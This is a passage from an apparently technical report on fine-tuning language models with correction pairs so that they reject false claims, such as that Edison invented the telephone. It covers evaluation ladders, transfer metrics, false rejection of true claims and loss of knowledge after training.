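In the Edison pair, the prompt mentions the telephone and the answer then gives Bell's name, so training covers the step from the telephone to Bell. The step from Bell to the telephone gets almost no training, because the telephone appears in the answer only as "it" and the model never has to produce "telephone" after Bell's name. Writing "the patent for the telephone" would help a little, although the model could still copy the word from the question. A second training example that starts from Bell, such as "What did Alexander Graham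 Bell patent in March 1876?", trains the step from Bell to the telephone properly.

The correction may also fail when the question starts from the invention instead of from Edison. A model could deny the claim whenever someone mentions Edison and still name him when a user asks, "Who invented the telephone?"

### A test ladder for a single claim

A correction can fail in many ways, so a single paraphrase score is not enough. The following list starts with the training question and moves to uses that resemble it less and less.

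| Rung | Question or request | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone? | The model denies that he did. |
| Paraphrase | In what year did Edison come up with the telephone? | The model denies that he did. |
| Reversed question | Who invented the telephone? | The model does not credit Edison. |
| False presupposition | What gave Edison the idea for the telephone? | The model rejects the premise and does not make up a story. |
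| Implied consequence | Did the inventor of the phonograph also invent the telephone? | The model answers no. |
| Long answer | Write a 500-word biography of Edison. | The text never says that he invented the telephone. |
| User pushback | The model has denied the claim, and the user replies that a textbook credits Edison. | The model keeps to its denial. |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a model may fail one test and pass the next. *CRANE* (2026) applies a similar series of five tests to a model that reads both text and images: the original question, a reworded one, a different photograph of the same thing, and two freer questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA scored between 78 and 97 per cent on all five tests, each with 100 questions. GRACE worked on the original question but not with a different photograph, because its stored edits apply only to exact matches. The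 fine-tuning results are encouraging, but they concern edited facts rather than denials.

Some of the questions in the paraphrase rung should avoid the training question's wording. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) includes a test that uses other names for the same subject. In the running example, "When did the Wizard of Menlo Park invent the telephone?" uses Edison's nickname, so a model that reacts only to the word "Edison" will fail. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses a language model to write three rewordings of each question and three questions about related facts that the edit should not change.

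The training question already contains a false presupposition, so the fourth rung has to change the task from giving a date to telling a story. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly puts false statements both in prompts that ask the model to verify them and in prompts that ask for other information. Using both kinds here can show whether a model has learned the correction but doesn't apply it, as when it denies the claim if asked to check it but still tells the story about Edison's idea.

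The implied consequence requires the model to combine the correction with the fact that Edison invented the phonograph. A developer should first check that the model can recall this second fact, because without it the model could fail even if the correction had carried over. The test also needs a matching question whose answer is yes, because otherwise a model that always answers no would pass.

Long answers need to be checked to the end. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often gave the right answer and then continued into repetition or error. One model had learned the answer "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". With task instructions in the prompt, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B got 75.1 per cent of the answers right when the researchers cut them off at the length of the reference answer, and 52.8 per cent when it wrote until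 it stopped. A biography of Edison might not mention the telephone until the third paragraph, so an automatic check of the opening sentence would miss an error there.

Evidence on whether a correction survives pushback comes mainly from models trained to accept false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false facts placed inside a special tag in the prompt. After two rebuttals, the trained models still maintained the false fact in 47 to 55 per cent of conversations, against 0.6 per cent for the original model. Training can thus make a model much less likely to abandon a claim, though these models still did so about half the time. A correction may last longer, because it usually agrees with what the model learned in pre-training, whereas these false facts contradicted it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* scores edits under prompts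 that cast doubt on the edited fact, so such tests are practical on a larger scale.

### Measuring how much of the correction carries over

A simple way to measure paraphrase transfer is to compare the gain on paraphrases with the gain on the trained wording:

transferred share = (paraphrases after − paraphrases before) / (trained wording after − trained wording before)

Suppose that a model rejects 30 per cent of a set of false claims before training, in the trained wording and in paraphrases alike. After training, it rejects all of them in the trained wording and 60 per cent in paraphrases. The transferred share is

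(60 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 30 / 70 ≈ 43%

The model already made half of the rejections in the 60 per cent figure before training. A developer who looked only at the trained model, and compared 60 per cent with 100, might wrongly conclude that 60 per cent of the correction had carried over.

The rejection rate before training can differ between the original questions and the paraphrases, so it has to be measured for both. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded multiple-choice science questions and found that two models answered fewer of them correctly, without any new training. If the model in the example had already rejected 50 per cent of the paraphrases before training, the transferred share would be (60 − 50) / 70, or about 14 per cent.

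The way a developer chooses the claims can create such a difference. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the QAEdit questions that it had got wrong before the edit, so accuracy on the original wording starts at zero. Accuracy on the paraphrases need not, because a model that fails one wording may succeed with another. The results for GRACE give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its edits rarely apply to a reworded question, so the model mostly answers as it did before, and in Llama 3 8B it was right on 10.3 per cent of the paraphrases. The fine-tuning method reached 56.0 per cent on the trained wording and 57.6 per cent on paraphrases in the same model, which looks like complete transfer. If the unedited model would have got about 10.3 per cent of the paraphrases right, the share falls to

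(57.6 − 10.3) / 56.0 ≈ 84%

The test paraphrases must also stay out of the training data. In the example with 43 per cent, if half of the test questions had slipped into training and the model now rejected the false claim every time in that half, its score on the whole set would be 80 per cent. The transferred share would appear to be (80 − 30) / 70, or 71 per cent, although the model was no better at handling new wordings.

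Removing exact copies of training questions from the test set is only the first step. *EngramEdit* (2026) checks that its test paraphrases do not match the training versions, either exactly or after normalising the text, but notes that different wordings can still share short sequences of words. "In what year did Edison invent the telephone?" would pass a check for exact copies but would test very little if the training included "When did Edison invent the telephone?" It is safer to set aside whole types of question for testing, for example by training on questions about dates and places and testing on questions about motives and methods.

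Small test sets make the transferred share unreliable. With 100 claims and one paraphrase each, a result of 60 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Even if the other three figures were exact, the transferred share could be from 29 to 57 per cent. Writing ten paraphrases of each claim helps less than it seems to, because a model that fails one is likely to fail others. The share also becomes meaningless when the model already rejected nearly all of the claims before training, since the gain on the trained wording is then close to zero. It is therefore best to publish all four percentages along with the share.

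To tell whether the model has learned about these claims in particular, the developer also needs to ask the same kinds of question about false claims left out of the training. If the rejection rate for those claims also rises, say from 30 to 50 per cent, then 20 of the 30 points gained on paraphrases would probably have come without training on the corrected claims.

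## Whether training on some false claims teaches a model to reject others

No training set can cover every falsehood, so the value of correction pairs depends largely on whether learning to reject some false claims helps a model reject others. The most direct evidence comes from the model immunization experiments of Raza and colleagues, whose models rejected far more unfamiliar false claims after training. But the main test contained only false claims, so the models may have become better at recognising falsehoods or just more likely to reject any claim, true or false.

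### The model immunization experiments

Raza and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, on a mixture in which 5 per cent of the examples were false claims with corrections. They counted how many of the 200 held-out false claims each model rejected, and ran TruthfulQA before and after training. The table gives the results from their project page.

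| Model | New false claims rejected, before | After | TruthfulQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 41.5% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.0% | 74.5% | 35.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 47.5% | 79.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.0% | 82.5% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| Average | 45.8% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 52.5% |

With 200 claims, the 95 per cent margin of error around a rate of 76 per cent is

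1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points either way. The choice of claims therefore can't explain a rise of 30 points, though it could explain the gap of 4.5 points between Llama 2 and Mistral after training.

Raza and colleagues' smaller 2025 experiment, which used 500 false claims, had a similar result. After the training, the score of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, rose from about 60 to 78 per cent on truthfulness and fell from 85 to 84 per cent on general factual questions. The revised paper also mentions "preliminary experiments" in which immunization improved truthfulness, but the only source it cites for them is the study of masked images. Raza and colleagues call their argument primarily conceptual and say that thorough testing is still needed.

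#### The missing control

The next table gives Raza and colleagues' results for different doses in Mistral 7B. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of false claims | New false claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
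| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues label the top row "0%", but it shows the original model, not one fine-tuned on the true examples alone. Some of the 17-point rise between the top two rows could therefore come from fine-tuning on tens of thousands of true question-answer pairs. The model might, for example, learn from those pairs to give short factual answers, which could change how it responds to a false claim.

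The comparison between 2 and 5 per cent is fairer, because both models were fine-tuned. The rejection rate rose by 14.5 points and the TruthfulQA score by 8, so the false claims probably contribute to the gains. Between 5 and 20 per cent, the rejection rate rose by 6 more points but the TruthfulQA score by only 1. This pattern would appear if the model became more likely to reject claims without becoming more truthful. But 6 points is only 12 claims out of 200, and the mixtures probably differed in other ways too.

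#### Training on health claims alone

In another experiment, the training set contained false claims about health but none about politics or science. The model then rejected 84.2 per cent of new health claims, 68.5 per cent of science claims and 61.8 per cent of political claims. Raza and colleagues describe this as partial transfer and suggest that the model learned patterns common to misinformation, such as hedging and invented citations.

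The results do not include each subject's rejection rate before training, so they do not show how much transfer there was. If the model already rejected 45.8 per cent of the claims in every subject, the average in the main experiment, then training on health raised the rate by 38 points for health and 16 points for politics, and about 42 per cent of the gain carried over. But if the model already rejected 60 per cent of the political claims, the rate for politics rose by less than 2 points.

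The gap between health and politics is also hard to interpret, because political claims may just be harder. They often depend on a particular statistic or on what someone said in a speech. Training a model on all three subjects would show how much of the gap remains when the training includes politics. The science result may overstate the transfer, because the science claims come from Snopes and AFP Fact Check, which also check many medical claims.

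#### No true claims in the test

A model that denied everything would reject all 200 claims and get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained extensively on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they report no rejection rate for true claims.

The omission is more serious because the false examples in the training data were bare claims and the true ones were questions. A model could learn to reject every statement and answer every question. It would then reject false claims on any subject, which would look like cross-claim transfer.

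The health experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that the model rejects every bare claim. Such a model would do equally well on health and politics, but the rates differed by 22 points. The model must have responded to something in the claims themselves, though this could be the typical style of health myths rather than their falsity.

The improvement on TruthfulQA is more reassuring, because that test consists of questions rather than claims. But a preference for denials could raise this score too, so the improvement needs to be checked on the subset of questions that Namjoo and colleagues released.

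### Transfer in related studies

FalseQA pairs false premises with true ones, which avoids the main weakness of the immunization test. In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained models on 1,187 of these pairs and tested them on 687 others, so the test measures transfer to new premises.

Since the two kinds of question are equally common, the share of true premises that a model accepts follows from its overall accuracy:

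true premises accepted = 2 × accuracy − false premises recognised

The table applies this formula to two models. MACAW is a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and the version of GPT-3 is text-davinci-002.

| Model | False premises recognised | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 98.5% | 8% |
| GPT-3, four example pairs in the prompt | 90.6% | 61% |
| MACAW, before fine-tuning | 8.7% | 99% |
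| MACAW, after fine-tuning | 88.8% | 85% |

GPT-3 without examples recognised almost all the false premises but handled only 8 per cent of the true ones correctly, so it would look almost perfect on a test with only false premises. The fine-tuned MACAW recognised slightly fewer false premises but still accepted most of the true ones. Its improvement is therefore good evidence that training on some false premises can help a model recognise others.

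Hu and colleagues also found that 256 training pairs were enough for models with at least 2.7 billion parameters to label more than 70 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of pairs doubled, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the knowledge and that training activated it, because so few questions can't supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of unrelated ones.

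But the transfer in FalseQA was between similar questions. The same twenty annotators wrote both the training and test questions, and many of the premises are absurd. A model can learn to notice that fish don't walk on streets without learning to question a common misconception. Hu and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT already answered such questions satisfactorily, so the gains might be smaller in a newer model.

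#### From false premises to common misconceptions

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on FalseQA carries over to common misconceptions. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, they fine-tuned three models on questions from FalseQA and from their own data set, MisFactQA, whose questions contain one or more factual errors, such as the wrong year or category for a Nobel Prize. They tested the models on a 684-question multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which was not used in training. The table gives accuracy before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

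| Model | FalseQA | MisFactQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6 → 65.7% | 39.0 → 61.2% | 67.1 → 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 → 48.4% | 30.2 → 44.6% | 48.7 → 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.0 → 53.6% | 24.2 → 37.5% | 63.7 → 66.1% |

Learning to reject one kind of false premise did little to improve accuracy on questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 5 to 22 points on new questions from the data sets used in training, but by less than 4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. With 684 questions, even the largest TruthfulQA gain is barely outside the margin of error for a single score.

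Raza and colleagues report a much larger gain on TruthfulQA, 12.4 points. One possible reason is that they trained on claims from fact-checkers, which resemble the misconceptions in TruthfulQA more closely than the absurdities in FalseQA do. If so, a developer who wants to reduce popular misconceptions should train on examples of them, because more invented false premises would not make up for their absence. But the two studies used different models and training settings, and the immunization study had no control, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

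Wang and colleagues' own method, DEDUCE, has the model follow a longer procedure. The model first splits the user's question into factual claims and checks each one. It then drafts a plan for the answer, criticises the plan from another perspective, and writes an answer that corrects the errors. One version of the method uses prompts alone, and another fine-tunes a model on the results.

The fine-tuned version scored 74 to 80 per cent on FalseQA and 65 to 71 per cent on MisFactQA, well above ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers report no TruthfulQA score for it, so it is unknown whether this advantage carries over to common misconceptions. They also do not score questions with true premises separately, although these make up 213 of the 900 FalseQA test questions.

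#### From invented terms to other errors

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel ran a control that the immunization study lacks. They trained 400 pairs of models, with HypoTermInstruct in the training mixture of only one model in each pair, and tested them on new invented terms.

The main score, the HypoTerm Score, depends on whether the model identifies the invented term as nonexistent without doing the same to the real one. The table gives the median percentage-point difference between the models in each pair. FactScore measures how many of the individual facts in a longer text, such as a biography, are correct.

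| Model | HypoTerm Score | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 |

The same data had a large effect on how Gemma handled new invented terms and hardly any on how Llama did. A developer therefore can't assume that a data set will transfer as well in one model as in another. Because the models in each pair differed only in their training data, the gains must come from the questions about invented terms and not from fine-tuning in general.

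The gains in FactScore were consistent but all below one point, even in Gemma. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel illustrate them with two biographies of the singer Liam Payne, one from the control model and one from the model trained on invented terms. Both wrongly called him an actor, but only the control went on to make up an acting career. The researchers chose this example from the pair of models with the largest difference in score, so it shows a larger effect than is typical.

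Another reason to doubt that this training would help with misconceptions is that invented terms are unfamiliar to the model, so it can learn to respond to a lack of information. The claim that Edison invented the telephone contains familiar names that often occur together, so learning to be cautious about unfamiliar names would not teach a model to reject it.

### Better use of knowledge or a habit of denying

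After training on corrections, a model may reject more claims that weren't in the training data because it has learned to use knowledge it already had. For example, it might already know that cracking one's knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, and training on other corrections might teach it to apply such knowledge when a user assumes otherwise. Alternatively, the training may lower the level of doubt at which the model rejects a claim. It would then reject the claim about knuckles more often, but also reject more true claims.

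Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates these two effects. It measures how well a model distinguishes false claims from true ones by

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of false claims that the model rejects, F is the share of true claims that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the model only becomes more inclined to reject claims, H and F both rise and d′ stays the same, but d′ rises if the model uses its knowledge better to tell true claims from false ones.

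In the immunization experiments, H rose from 45.8 to 76.0 per cent on average. F was not measured, but if the models rejected, say, 10 per cent of true claims before training, their d′ was about 1.2. If training only made them more willing to reject claims in general, d′ would have stayed the same and F would have risen to about 32 per cent. If F had stayed at 10 per cent, d′ would have risen to about 2.0. The published results are compatible with both outcomes.

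On FalseQA, MACAW rejected 8.7 per cent of the false premises and about 1 per cent of the true ones before fine-tuning, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. After fine-tuning, it rejected 88.8 per cent of the false premises and about 15 per cent of the true ones, and d′ rose to about 2.3. If d′ had stayed the same, it would have rejected about 60 per cent of the true premises. The figures from before fine-tuning come from only 100 pairs of questions, but even if MACAW had rejected half as many true premises before fine-tuning, the prediction would still be about 50 per cent. MACAW became more inclined to reject premises in general, but it also got much better at telling false ones from true ones.

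#### Evidence that models already have the knowledge

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* provides the clearest evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. In that study, GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics questions that came with false equations, and its score counted only questions it had already answered correctly without them. The table shows its accuracy with and without the false equations, before and after fine-tuning on 1,054 examples of early correction.

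| Set-up | Without false equations | With false equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.03% | 85.64% |
| Instruction to correct errors | 96.13% | 88.21% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.31% | 95.11% |
| Fine-tuning and instruction | 95.71% | 95.68% |

The false equations lowered the original model's accuracy by about 12 points on questions it could solve. An instruction to correct errors recovered less than 3 of these points, while fine-tuning recovered more than 9. Since the model already knew how to solve the problems, the fine-tuning must have changed how it responded to the user's errors. But the gain may be smaller for facts that a model has to remember, such as who patented the telephone, because it can't check them by redoing a calculation, as it can for an equation.

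The researchers also placed corrections at different points in the reasoning of smaller Llama models, and the earliest ones helped most. This supports opening the answer with the denial, as correction pairs usually do.

Prompting experiments also suggest that models have more knowledge than they use. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.7 per cent on TruthfulQA without help, 64.8 per cent with examples in the prompt, and 67.1 per cent with the DEDUCE prompts, all without any change to its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on FalseQA and MisFactQA raised the same model's score to only 52.5 per cent, so the model still didn't use much of the knowledge it had.

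Simply warning a model that the question might contain errors sometimes has a similar effect. On a sample of 199 items, a warning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on questions with a false premise from 11.6 to 43.0 per cent. Its accuracy on correct questions also rose slightly, from 61.0 to 63.8 per cent, which suggests that the warning did more than make the model quicker to deny. But the same warning barely improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 12B on questions with a false premise.

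#### Evidence that models become quicker to correct

A model can start to correct people much more often without becoming better at it. In the study of false equations, instructing Llama 3.2 1B to correct errors raised the share of its answers that attempted a correction from 2.25 to 51.5 per cent. The share with a wrong or incomplete correction rose from 1 to 47.75 per cent, so nearly all of the additional corrections were faulty. The model's accuracy on the problems also fell. These changes came from an instruction, not from training, but training that rewards corrections could have the same effect on a model that lacks the knowledge to make them.

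The fine-tuning results for MisFactQA show a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model identified most of the errors in a question, which they call the correction rate, and how often its response contained the right answer. The table gives the rise in each, in percentage points, after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Correction rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
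| Qwen2.5 7B | +21.7 | +22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +38.1 | +14.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +27.8 | +13.3 |

In Qwen, right answers increased as much as corrections did. In Llama and Gemma, corrections increased at least twice as much as right answers, so these models often learned to object to an error without being able to say what was true. Every question in MisFactQA contains an error, so these objections could be right even when the model did not supply the correct fact.

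Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel found less sign that the models had learned to refuse in general. On questions about real terms, the median rise in explicit refusals was at most 1.84 points, and the models gave substantive answers slightly more often than before. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also became better at telling real terms from invented ones, which suggests that the models were distinguishing the two more finely and not just refusing more often.

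The researchers also report that the activation direction representing uncertainty is nearly at right angles to the one representing knowledge. They take this to mean that a model can learn to admit uncertainty without losing facts. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. The reported values are about that size, so they are weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

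#### A test that would separate the explanations

The immunization experiment could settle the question if it added a control model fine-tuned only on the true examples, a matching true claim for every false one in the test, and a check of how accurately the model answered questions about the claims before training. For the claim about knuckles, a neutral question could be "What effect does cracking your knuckles have on your joints?" The developer would ask a question like this several times for each claim and sort the claims by whether the model reliably gave the right answer.

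The two explanations then predict different changes relative to the control:

| Test item | Better use of knowledge | Habit of denying |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, and the model knew the truth | Many more rejections | More rejections |
| False claim, and the model did not know the truth | Little change | More rejections |
| True twin of a false claim | No more rejections than before | More rejections |
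| Replacement fact for a new claim | Right more often | Little change |

False claims about things the model knew nothing about, such as a minor painter's birthplace or a small river's length, are especially informative because the model can't recognise the error. If training on other claims makes the model reject these nearly as often as the ones it had the knowledge to reject, it can't be relying on that knowledge.

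Some of the true claims should also be written in the style of misinformation. If Raza and colleagues are right that models learn the patterns typical of false claims, a trained model will reject a true claim that comes with capital letters and a warning that "they" don't want people to know it, and will still accept a plainly worded falsehood. The only such pattern in the Edison claim is its false presupposition, which a model can't distinguish from a true one unless it has learned who invented what.

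## When the model rejects true claims or loses other knowledge

Training on correction pairs can make a model deny true claims and can damage knowledge that the corrections never mention. The best-documented case of false rejection is Tülu 3, which denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues traced this error to the roughly 250 examples in CoCoNot that deny false claims about inventions.

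### False rejection in Tülu 3 and other models

To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of these denials and different numbers of correctly answered questions in the same form about real inventions. Models that saw fewer denials or more true examples rejected fewer true inventions. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced these mistakes, so its general examples of pushing back against users had contributed too. In all cases the models still rejected false inventions more than 90 per cent of the time, so a developer can train a model to reject fewer true claims while still rejecting most false ones. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, but the error about Franklin appeared in the finished Tülu 3, after two further stages of training.

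True examples may help because they increase the loss of a model that always denies. If the data contains only denials, always denying adds no loss. With 250 denials and 250 true examples, a model that uses only the form of the question can do no better than give each kind of opening a probability of one half, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, per example. It can avoid this loss only by telling real inventions from false ones. With 250 denials and 50 true examples, the avoidable loss still averages 0.45 per example, so even a few true examples provide much of the incentive to learn the difference.

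A model can reject a true claim even when it has the relevant knowledge. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They then asked it about another sum in many wordings, 20 times each. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Share of answers that were "no" |
|---|---|
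| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? (just checking) | 85% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings set off the denial, and they did not trace it to particular training examples. Asking only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have missed the problem, so developers who train on correction pairs need to test for false rejection with several wordings of each true claim.

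A single name can also trigger a rejection. Tülu 3's training data contains several examples of refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model then rejected harmless questions about that phone. Correction pairs with many denials about Edison could similarly lead a model to reject questions about his real inventions.

Tülu 3 also rejected fewer true inventions when the prompt began with earlier questions and answers, even if those answers denied false inventions. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to deny when given a short question on its own, so any earlier text made the prompt less like the training data. Anthropic's published system prompts similarly reduced inappropriate behaviour in Claude models without removing it. A developer should therefore test true claims both with and without the instructions that the finished product will use.

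### The cost on ordinary questions

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for handling false presuppositions on four sets of questions. Each set also contains ordinary questions, whose presuppositions are true. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. An answer to a question with a false presupposition got a 5 if it identified and explained the error. An answer to an ordinary question got a 5 if it treated the question as normal, even if the answer was incorrect. The scores on ordinary questions therefore measure false rejection but not accuracy.

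In almost all settings, methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. How much this matters depends on how often users ask each kind of question. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false presupposition in about 13 per cent of them. They used this share to calculate a weighted score:

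weighted score = 0.13 × (score on false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

#### Results from prompting

Most of the methods change only the prompt. The next table applies the formula to Gemini 3 Flash's scores on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer. The model had no documents to consult, and the averages come from the published distribution of scores.

| Method | False presuppositions | Ordinary questions | Weighted score |
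|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt optimised on false presuppositions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Decide first whether the question has a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that direct answering had the best weighted score and that first deciding whether a question contained a false assumption had the worst. In this setting, though, the prompt optimised on both kinds of question did as well as direct answering and corrected more false presuppositions. Including ordinary questions in the optimisation removed most of the harm but also made the gain much smaller.

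The researchers blame weak fact-checking. They gave models the presuppositions of each question, already written out, and asked whether each was true. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B rejected 96 per cent of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth but also 84.5 per cent of the true ones, a d′ of only about 0.7. Gemini 3 Flash with web search did much better on simpler questions built from a database of facts, rejecting 94 per cent of the false presuppositions and accepting 76 per cent of the true ones. Models seem to reject what they can't confirm, so a prompt that asks them to check every premise will produce many false rejections on subjects they know little about.

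#### Results from fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, using the method Hu and colleagues used for FalseQA. This is closer to training on correction pairs, and the outcome depended heavily on the data. CREPE, the other data set, contains questions people asked on Reddit. In the table, a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct handling.

| Data set | False presuppositions, before → after | Ordinary questions, before → after |
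|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 1 → 89% | 100 → 0% |
| CREPE | 24 → 19% | 98 → 93% |

After training on Cancer-Myth, the model rejected every ordinary question about cancer in the test. It had probably learned to deny whenever the subject was cancer, because every training question about cancer had a denial as its answer. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers to its ordinary questions, so the researchers took true examples from a set of school science questions instead. When they added all the available documents to the prompt, the model still rejected every ordinary question but failed to recognise 82 per cent of the false presuppositions, which suggests that its denials were largely independent of what was false in the question.

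For CREPE, the training data included ordinary questions from the same source, and the trained model made few false rejections. But it did not get better at correcting false presuppositions. CREPE's errors may be too varied or too subtle for a model of this size to learn from a few thousand examples. Together, the two results show that including true examples from the same source can prevent a collapse on ordinary questions, but doesn't ensure that the model learns to make corrections.

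#### How large a loss is acceptable

An invented example shows how to weigh a gain on false presuppositions against a loss elsewhere. Suppose that training on correction pairs raises correct handling of false presuppositions from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers correct handling of ordinary questions from 98 to 88 per cent. With a share of 13 per cent, the overall scores are

before: 0.13 × 30 + 0.87 × 98 ≈ 89.2%

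after: 0.13 × 90 + 0.87 × 88 ≈ 88.3%

The training has made the model slightly worse overall, although it gained 60 points on one kind of question and lost only 10 on the other. The break-even loss x is the one at which the two changes cancel out:

0.87 × x = 0.13 × 60, so x = 7.8 / 0.87 ≈ 9.0 points

After training on FalseQA, MACAW recognised false premises 80 percentage points more often but accepted true ones about 14 points less often. If 13 per cent of questions had false premises, a 12-point loss on the true ones would be enough to cancel the gain, so this training would have lowered the overall score slightly.

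The 13 per cent is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. Across that range, from 6 to 20 per cent, the break-even loss in the invented example runs from about 4 to 15 points. Wang and colleagues add that the share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where the people asking often lack background knowledge. The formula also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a myth about cancer treatment does twice as much harm as doubting a sound question, the break-even loss doubles to about 18 points. A developer should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before training, because afterwards it is easy to pick weights that make the result look good.

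### Corrections that the model cannot draw from its own knowledge

Even a true correction can require the model to state something it never learned or that conflicts with what it learned. The developer can check for this before training by asking the model neutral questions, such as "Who received the telephone patent in 1876?"

| Answers before training | What the correction is to the model |
|---|---|
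| The model reliably names Bell, but still gives a date when asked when Edison invented the telephone | A known fact that it fails to use |
| It names different people each time or says that it doesn't know | A new fact |
| It reliably names Edison | A fact that contradicts its knowledge |

One answer can combine these cases. If a model has learned that Bell received the patent but not the date, March 7, 1876, then the denial and the name in the answer are already learned and only the date is new.

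#### New facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's old knowledge when it learns new facts. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

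Accuracy on these held-out facts first rose to 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. The fine-tuning itself therefore did little harm, and learning new facts caused most of the loss. The researchers report the same trends in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

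They traced the loss to interference between similar names. In one experiment, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts about places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With random labels, the drop was at most 4 points, although the model had learned just as many facts.

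Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k and each answer has a vector u. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u(y), u(new answer) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(new subject), k(old subject)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets mark the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also goes up for Milan, because the model represents the two places similarly. A random label has little in common with Milan, so the last factor is small. The model loses an old fact when the wrong answer's score overtakes the right one's, which happens sooner if the model was less sure of the fact.

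Correction pairs mostly involve real names, so they are more like Bergadena than like the random labels. Teaching a model new facts about Bell could disturb what it knows about Edison, Gray or Meucci. The effect may be modest, though, because the immunization corpus contains fewer than 2,000 false claims and a model will already know many of the corrections. Raza and colleagues' results fit this, since Mistral's general knowledge score fell only slightly at the doses they recommend. An average over general questions could still hide a larger loss on facts close to the corrected ones, so a developer would have to test those facts separately.

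#### Fitting the answer to what the model knows

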